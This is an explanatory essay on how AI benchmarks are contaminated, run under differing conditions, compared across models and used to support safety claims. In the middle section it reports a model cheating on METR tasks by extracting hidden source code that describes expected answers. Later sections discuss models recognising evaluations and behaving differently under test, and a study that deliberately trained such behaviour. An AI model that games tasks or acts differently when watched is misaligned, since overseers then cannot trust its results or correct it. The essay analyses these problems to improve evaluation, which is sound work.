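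Developers now often search their training data for test items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a search for word sequences shared with any of 208 benchmarks. In the worst part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. In a collection of 10 million documents, that would be 2,600 matches, enough to cover a 500-item test five times. The developers removed the matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they reported results, so someone who runs one of the other 190 has less protection.

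Their search also can't find paraphrased or translated items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that fragments of solutions, online discussions and AI-generated training data can still lead a model to the answer after a developer has removed every exact copy.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of test items. AI judges counted a training example as a duplicate if it posed the same task as a test item, posed a broader task that included it, or supplied the key insight needed to solve it. The search found duplicates of items from major reasoning benchmarks. Training a model on duplicates of some of a benchmark's items could also improve its accuracy on the other items, but mostly not on related benchmarks.

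This result weakens a common check for contamination. Suppose a keeper publishes 250 items, hides 50 similar ones and finds that a model scores 70% on both sets. The model has probably not memorised the public answers, but duplicates in its training data may have raised both scores. A rebuilt test set like Recht and colleagues' might not reveal the problem, for the same reason. The keeper would need a differently made test of the same ability to find it. The ranking of models could still be right if every developer's training data contained about the same number of duplicates, but few developers publish enough of it for anyone to check.

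### Four ways to protect the items

| Arrangement | Example | What outsiders can inspect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items with a hidden part | Kaggle contests, which base the final ranking on answers they never scored in public | The public part | Similar training material can raise both scores |
| Fresh items each season | CASP | All items, once the round is over | One season may be harder than another |
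| Items held by a third party | Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards | A description of the test | The developer's servers receive the questions |
| Secure testing | NIST's blind tests | The test protocol and the results | Developers must hand over their models |

Hiding part of a benchmark takes few resources, but the hidden part has to be large. The 50 hidden items planned for FrontierMath would have been too few to detect a modest advantage from having seen the other items.

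Fresh items give better protection against memorisation. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of competitions for testing generative AI, argues that no test item should closely resemble anything in the training data. But new items also make progress harder to measure, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Suppose the best score is 60% in spring and 66% in autumn. If the spring winner, unchanged, scores 65% on the autumn items, then five of the six points came from easier items and only one from a better model. Keepers should therefore rerun old models every season, which they can do only if the developers keep those models available.

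Some keepers ask people to write new items that the best current models get wrong. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's research group proved that progress on these dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, even with new questions.

When a third party holds the items, it usually has to send them to the developer's computers to get answers. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A student forgets most of the questions, but a developer can record every one that reaches its servers. SEAL tries to exclude models that may already have seen its prompts. Without such a rule, the items stay hidden only from developers whose models have never been tested, which favours established developers over newcomers. Scale AI also sells training data to developers, so its customers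 may get practice material that resembles the test even if nobody leaks a question.

Secure testing prevents the developer from recording the test items because the keeper runs the model on its own machines. The developer then has to trust the keeper with the model, which is very valuable. In principle, the developer and keeper could use a sealed computer whose contents neither can read, but both would have to trust whoever built it.

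### The case for hiding parts of a test

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the answers, the marking rule and the method of combining the marks. The design is the ability that the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does measure it.

They support private content with models from economics, in which a keeper sets a test and a developer decides how to divide its effort. In one model, the keeper announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort for coding and mathematics. If it knows that coding counts for 90% of the score, it will put all 10 into coding and earn 9 points. If coding is equally likely to count for 90% or 10%, the same choice earns either 9 points or 1. Putting five units into each subject always earns 5 points,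 which is also the average from putting all 10 into coding. A cautious developer will therefore work on both.

Secrecy can also backfire in these models. Developers who pool their results can work out part of a fixed hidden test, which puts other developers at a disadvantage. The test may also become less accurate if its keeper misjudges what developers believe about it. Truong and colleagues accept that the case for secrecy depends on whether developers respond to a known test with tricks or with real improvements. If they would make real improvements, hiding what is tested wastes some of their effort.

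They also draw the line between content and design awkwardly. They count the marking rule and the method of combining marks as content, and argue from Arena's experience that a keeper should hide such rules, but elsewhere they say that scoring criteria should be public. Publishing the rules is better for a test that rivals are supposed to accept, because a small change in weights can decide who wins. A developer that loses under a secret formula cannot tell whether the keeper chose it before or after seeing the results.

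### Can open procedures replace open items?

A benchmark has *open items* if outsiders can read its questions and answers, and *open procedures* if they can read how the keeper wrote, checked and scored them, which harness it used and who had access. Truong and colleagues' proposal relies on open procedures for the trust that open items would otherwise provide.

Open procedures let outsiders check whether a test covers the right subject, whether it has enough items to support a three-point difference in scores, and whether a sponsor had the answers. Disclosing OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, for example, would not have revealed any of the benchmark's questions.

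A sound procedure can still produce bad items. OpenAI had three engineers review each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified and described the process publicly, but about 16% of the final problems turned out to have serious faults. Finding these faults required reading the problems and their tests. A published procedure also doesn't fully determine how hard a test will be. ImageNet's creators had documented their methods unusually well, and Recht and colleagues followed them closely to build a new test set, but models scored more than ten points lower on it.

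Studies of how well scores predict later results can partly substitute for reading the items. The SAT's owner publishes such studies, comparing scores with students' later college grades. An AI benchmark's keeper could similarly test whether scores predict how much work a model completes successfully for customers. Good predictions would be some evidence that the hidden items are sound, because a test with many errors in its answer key should predict poorly. But a test whose answer key is wrong on 10% of items might still rank models well enough to predict which will be more useful, while making even a perfect model appear to fail a tenth of the tasks.

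A keeper can also publish some of the items. Suppose 16% of the items in a hidden 500-item test are faulty and the keeper publishes 50 drawn at random. On average, eight of the 50 will be faulty, and the chance that none is faulty is about 1 in 10,000. Someone other than the keeper should draw the sample, since the keeper could otherwise pick its best items. Publishing the sample uses up a tenth of the test, because models may train on those 50 items afterwards.

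The keeper can publish the rest when it retires the test. If it releases a digital fingerprint of the full set before any model takes the test, anyone can later confirm that it didn't change the questions after seeing the scores. But buyers and officials may have relied on the scores for years before the questions come out. To find faulty items earlier, rival developers could each nominate an outside expert to read the whole test under a confidentiality agreement before any of their models takes it, although every extra reader could leak it.

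## When a capability score becomes an agreed reference point

Rivals who trust a benchmark's hidden items can still disagree about what a score on it shows. The score becomes a reference point only when each rival accepts it and knows the others do too, which requires them all to have taken the same test under conditions that everyone knows. AI developers now advertise results on hundreds of benchmarks, but most of these benchmarks appear in only one developer's advertised results.

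### Few tests in common

For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected every benchmark that 11 leading developers named in press releases and blog posts announcing 139 models in 2025. The developers, seven American or European and four Chinese, named 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one model.

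A few tests were widely used. AIME 2025, that year's edition of the mathematics exam, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, followed by GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The tenth most common test appeared in only 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 only 22% of the time. Choices also differed by region, with GPQA Diamond ranking first among Western developers but eighth among Chinese ones.

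Of the people who wrote the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry, 39.0% at universities and 0.4% for governments. For tests released in 2025 and used by Western developers, industry's share of authors was 64.5%. "Industry" includes data companies and other firms, so these figures don't show how often developers wrote the tests for their own models.

Developers also described the same test in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper says the benchmark measures coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices", chosen to tell a story of progress.

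The shifting labels are good evidence for this, because a test's subject doesn't change when a company launches a new model. The count of rarely used tests is weaker evidence. An image generator and a programming assistant need different tests, so developers would report many tests that nobody else used even if they weren't trying to tell a story. The study also leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers may report more tests in common, and it can't show why a company picked a benchmark.

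### One test, many ways to run it

Two developers who report scores on the same benchmark may not have run the same test. OpenAI used only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties, according to Epoch AI. A model that solves 334 of the 477 scores 70%. On all 500, it would score between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 omitted problems it solved.

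Epoch AI compared four software packages that people use to run GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions. The packages differ in their prompts and in their default temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the standard error is about 3 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch AI also found that leading developers' own GPQA scores didn't differ significantly from its measurements. For a simple question-and-answer benchmark, the exact test conditions probably matter little today.

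They matter much more when a model has to use tools over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. On tau-bench, in which a model serves a simulated customer, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between using its own software connection and using the standard one.

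Anyone testing an open model must also choose a company to host it. According to Epoch AI's charts, cited in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through the best hosts and below 40% through the worst. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived at once, and others cut answers short. Epoch AI deliberately counted these failures as wrong answers in this experiment, but it normally fixes such errors before publishing a score. Careless testers might therefore report scores 40 points apart, while careful testers would disagree by much less.

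A score can depend on conditions that few readers would think to ask about. Anthropic traced a mismatch between its Terminal-Bench scores and the public ones to how each system enforced memory limits. Its own system stopped a program as soon as it exceeded the limit, while the public leaderboard's system allowed a brief excess.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The most striking case so far involves GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a player must work out. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the same hidden games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and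 condenses long histories, using features OpenAI built for its own products.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score (rounded cost) | Provider Adapter harness: score (rounded cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort settings. At high effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points.

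OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh every time. It also could no longer see its early moves once the record grew too long. Enabling two settings fixed both problems and raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize replies that a minimal harness treats all developers alike, and that a truly general system should cope with it.

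Both have a point, because they are answering different questions. Someone about to buy access to Astra will care more about how it performs with OpenAI's features switched on. Finding out whether OpenAI's model is better than Anthropic's requires a harness that neither company designed. Without one, people can mistake a good harness for a good model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia.

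ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores and the full table on launch day, yet many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% on that harness against 7.8%, still a very large improvement. Anyone could look up the conditions, but readers who did couldn't assume that others had. ARC Prize now labels each result on its leaderboard with the harness that produced it, which should help if people repeat the label along with the number.

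Rivals have even less reason to accept scores that a competitor measured. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. One was the FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

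### Which humans set the human level

Some scores are easier to interpret because they compare a system with people. The comparison depends on which people the tester recruits, what they already know, and how the tester handles the results of those who give up.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. If ten people try a level and only four finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, the baseline is 35. Astra took fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, with the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort.

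ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%. Both can be true if somebody solved each game but the typical player did not solve them all, or took many more actions than the baseline. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but a reader who sees "humans: 100%" next to a model's 62.7% could easily conclude that the model is worse than an ordinary person, when OpenAI's estimate puts it above the average tester.

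METR tests a very different group for its best-known measure, which depends on how long people take to complete a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as contractors who work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task length is 2 hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

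METR's task times leave out people who gave up, even after six hours, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors don't know the project, while a professional doing similar work at a company would. It recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer 2 hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the whole measure rests on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. A larger sample would make the times more precise, but METR would still have to decide whether "human" meant an average programmer, an expert or somebody who knew the code.

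MMMU and MMLU-Pro, two of the most popular tests of general knowledge, are meant to track progress towards AI that matches the top 10% of "skilled adults". Baack and colleagues point out that the framework behind this goal doesn't specify who those adults are or how many tasks a system must match them on.

### Linking models that took different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve the problem of scattered benchmarks by placing models on one scale even if they have no test in common. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

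score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means that a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. Software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores at once. Only differences between abilities affect the scores, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

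Suppose model A has taken only WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and model B has taken only ARC-AGI, an earlier set of ARC Prize's puzzles. Other models have taken both, and their results link the two tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives both a difficulty of 145.4, with a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A linking model with an ability of 140 should therefore score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. To find the ability behind a score s, we turn the formula round:

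C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

If model A scores 60% on WeirdML, its ability is 145.4 + 0.405/0.08, or 150.5. If model B scores 72% on ARC-AGI, its ability is 145.4 + 0.944/0.21, or 149.9. The two models are about equally able, although B's score is 12 percentage points higher.

The estimate for A is less stable than the one for B. A score 5 points lower would reduce A's estimated ability by 2.6 points, but B's by only 1.1. Epoch AI therefore leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

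This method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who devised it, acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that one number can't, but find that the simplification works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. Deviations from its predictions differed by company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If A's developer had trained it mainly for problems like WeirdML's, the calculation above would overrate A.

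A developer could exploit this by publishing only its best results. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which report bad scores as well as good ones. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across different settings and hosts. This filters out hosts that cut answers short, but also favours models tested more often.

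A model's score on the index can also change even if the model hasn't. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that adding new models and tests can slightly shift older ratings, because the software fits all the models and tests together, and that Epoch AI may revise the index's two fixed points. A contract or law that referred to "a score of 150" would have to specify the edition of the index.

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's measure and found that ability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's figures. That was encouraging because METR had used different tasks and a different method. But Epoch AI has since added METR's results to the index, so any agreement between the two is now less independent.

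Two of the five people who wrote the original paper worked at Google DeepMind, which also funded it. Anthropic has adopted the method, but with its own data. According to *Epoch AI*, an online note about the index, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. METR relied on this version in November 2026 when it reported on research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation, but a rival that doubted the result could not recalculate it without the internal tests. Rival companies seem to accept the index's method more readily than they share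 the data that would let others check its results.

### Ability measured in hours

METR's *time horizon* has a more intuitive unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first times people on each task. It then runs the model on every task six times and fits a curve to the results:

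Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β measures how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. A model with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.6 would complete 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of 8-hour tasks.

A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success on a particular 2-hour task can also be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

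METR's chart may be the closest thing the industry has to an agreed reference point. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to beat each other's time horizons, while investors study the chart for signs that progress is slowing. This competition is only weak evidence that the companies accept the measure, because a company can compete for a high score and still reject a low one.

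Time horizons are also an uneven measure of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

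METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models precisely. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated horizons more for recent models than for early ones, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

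### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness.

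| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the longest tasks, of which three succeed honestly, four involve cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These few tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%, so a moderate change in their success rate can move the horizon by days. For Sol, leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

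With the first figure, Sol looks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, and with the last it looks more than twenty times better. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer, who wants the job done as described. But it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success is harder to defend, since finding the answer in a hidden file is weak evidence that Sol can write the program.

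METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but says the review didn't change its conclusions. A competitor could accept METR's account and still have no agreed number to use. If OpenAI had published only the third figure, the competitor might not have known about the dispute over cheating.

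### Harder tasks and real work

METR can extend the scale with longer tasks, but work that takes people weeks often has no answer a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

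Tasks like these probably resemble research more closely than the old ones did, but a developer with a poor score can now blame the graders. Rivals can at least agree on the result when a program either passes its tests or fails them.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He cites internal OpenAI and Google data that put the horizon on real tasks far lower. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR has warned that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR (2026) adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, partly because the remaining failures take more human work to fix.

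Naam's evidence is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it is harder to compare. Employees decide which jobs to give an AI system, and they may hand over harder ones as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI and Google also have different staff and work, and neither can rerun the other's tasks.

### What reporting standards would add

Better reporting would at least let readers see when two scores aren't comparable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide that the agency released in January 2026 for people who test language models and agents. The guide covers defining the purpose of an evaluation and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026.

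The guide is voluntary. NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments from the consultation, so a developer can't learn from them which practices its rivals support. Knowing this would help turn a good practice into an agreed one.

To judge from the cases above, a useful report would give the test version, the number of items, the harness and effort setting, the host, the number of runs, and how failed requests and cheating were handled. Publishing this information takes almost no effort. With it, at least the people who read the details would not have compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

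Measuring how much each condition affects a score is more expensive. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels in both harnesses, and the costs it lists add up to about $359,000. Few university groups could afford that for one model on one test. Reporting standards also can't give developers a common test, so two companies could follow every practice in the guide and still publish scores on entirely different benchmarks.

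### Comparable scores or relevant ones

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a second NIST draft, NIST AI 200-2, which was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method for an organisation to build its own assessment, starting from its own objectives. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. NIST takes this approach because it considers the uses of AI too varied for one set of tests to suit them all.

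A hospital that wants software to summarise patient records would learn more from a trial on its own records than from any GPQA Diamond score. But the result might be of little use to anyone else. Suppose one hospital finds serious errors in 5% of its product's summaries, and a second hospital finds them in 8% of a rival product's summaries. The second product may be worse, or the second hospital may have more complicated patients or stricter reviewers.

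The two hospitals could borrow the idea behind Epoch AI's index and also test the same older model. If the older model makes errors in 10% of summaries at the first hospital and 16% at the second, each new product has half the older model's error rate, and the second product is probably as good as the first. The comparison would fail if the older model suited one hospital's records unusually well, so two or three shared models would be safer. Each hospital would have to pay for the extra runs, but it could keep its records private and use its own definition of a serious error.

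For a buyer with one job in mind, a local trial is usually a better guide than a shared benchmark, which is mainly useful for drawing up a shortlist. But rival developers, or governments negotiating a limit on AI capabilities, need a common test even if it suits none of them perfectly. They would also have to agree on the test harness and the rule on cheating before anyone knew whom those choices favoured.

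## What safety claims can rest on

A developer can show that its model writes working software by having it write some. It can't show this way that the model will never help anyone make a nerve agent, because that claim covers every request anyone might send. Refusals make the claim more believable but can't prove it, and one harmful answer would refute it. So rivals who struggle to agree on what a model can do will find it even harder to agree that the model is safe.

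### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If each request has the same chance p of getting a harmful answer, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n when that bound is small, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 30,000 harmful answers in 10 million such requests. The testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

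The number of harmful answers depends on how many requests are harmful. If only one in 10,000 of a developer's 10 million requests is harmful, the model receives 1,000 harmful requests, and the same bound allows about three harmful answers. This calculation is fair for ordinary use, but an attacker can keep trying. At 0.3% per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

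The bound is also too low if the trials aren't independent. If testers run 100 prompts ten times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt the same way, they have only 100 independent trials and a bound of 3%. The rule also gives no bound for requests that the testers didn't think of, which attackers will look for.

### From a failed test to a missing capability

Refusals would matter less if the model couldn't do the harm even when it tried. Developers therefore run *dangerous-capability tests*, which check whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network. If the model fails, they may infer that it lacks the capability. That inference needs three premises:

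1. The testers drew out the model's full effort.
2. The test covers the danger.
3. The model behaves in the test as it would in use.

It takes much less evidence to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. A model that breaks into a test network without cheating can break into similar networks, even if the testers chose a poor prompt.

Much of the advice on the first premise comes from *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government institutes completed it in July 2026. Getting a model to perform at the level an evaluator wants to measure is called *capability elicitation*. The guide warns that without it, evaluators may seriously misjudge what a model can do. A model may know an answer but refuse to give it, or do badly because of an unsuitable prompt, a low effort setting or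 a faulty host. The guide also cites work by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks. A report that a model failed therefore means little unless it gives the budget.

Elicitation also uses up test items. Evaluators who tune their prompts on the same items they use for their reported results will overfit, so the Network suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final result. Keeping 25% of a 500-item test would leave 125 items. If the model solves none of them, its success rate on similar items could still be as high as 2.4% under the rule of three.

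The second premise often fails because the tests that are easiest to score don't measure the danger directly. A multiple-choice exam on virology measures knowledge, but making a biological weapon also takes equipment, practical skill and a plan. A *human uplift study* is a more direct test, because it compares people who have an AI system with people who have only the usual resources, such as a web search. Many safety claims depend on uplift studies, tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. The Network's guide leaves out all four, though it may cover them later.

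### Models that recognise a test

The third premise has become harder to defend as models have learned to tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark or a live service, and the share of "test" answers was the record's score.

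The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model scored highest.

These figures probably overstate how well a model detects tests when it isn't asked to. They also depend on the models having answered honestly, and the real exchanges came from public collections that may not resemble a company's own traffic. Still, a model with a score of 0.89 can distinguish most tests from most real use.

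A model's awareness of being tested is a problem only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened this awareness. In one, doing so changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers.

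Remarks of this kind are also an unreliable sign of awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them extremely rare in its own tests. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, their rate rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Li and colleagues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often.

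A clean test record could be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises even some of the tests as tests. If a model passes all 1,000 tests but recognises 800 of them, and always behaves well in those, only the other 200 show how it behaves in use. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Testers don't know how often recognition changed the model's behaviour, so they can't simply correct the figure. Recognition can also make a model look less safe than it is, because the model may behave badly in a test that it takes for a harmless simulation.

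One possible remedy is to adjust the model's internal activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave in a test as it did with real users. But outside evaluators usually can't do this with a commercial model, and a method that works on behaviour researchers planted may not work on behaviour that arose in ordinary training.

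### Safety scores that rise with ability

A developer may instead cite a high score on a safety benchmark, but such a score can rise simply because the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed this for many of the safety benchmarks then in use.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score from its results on 12 capability benchmarks:

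capability of model i = Σ Bᵢₖ · wₖ

Here Bᵢₖ is the model's score on benchmark k, adjusted so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The weights wₖ come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. That sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by this sum, from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for opposite ones. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

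| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
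| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safety rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

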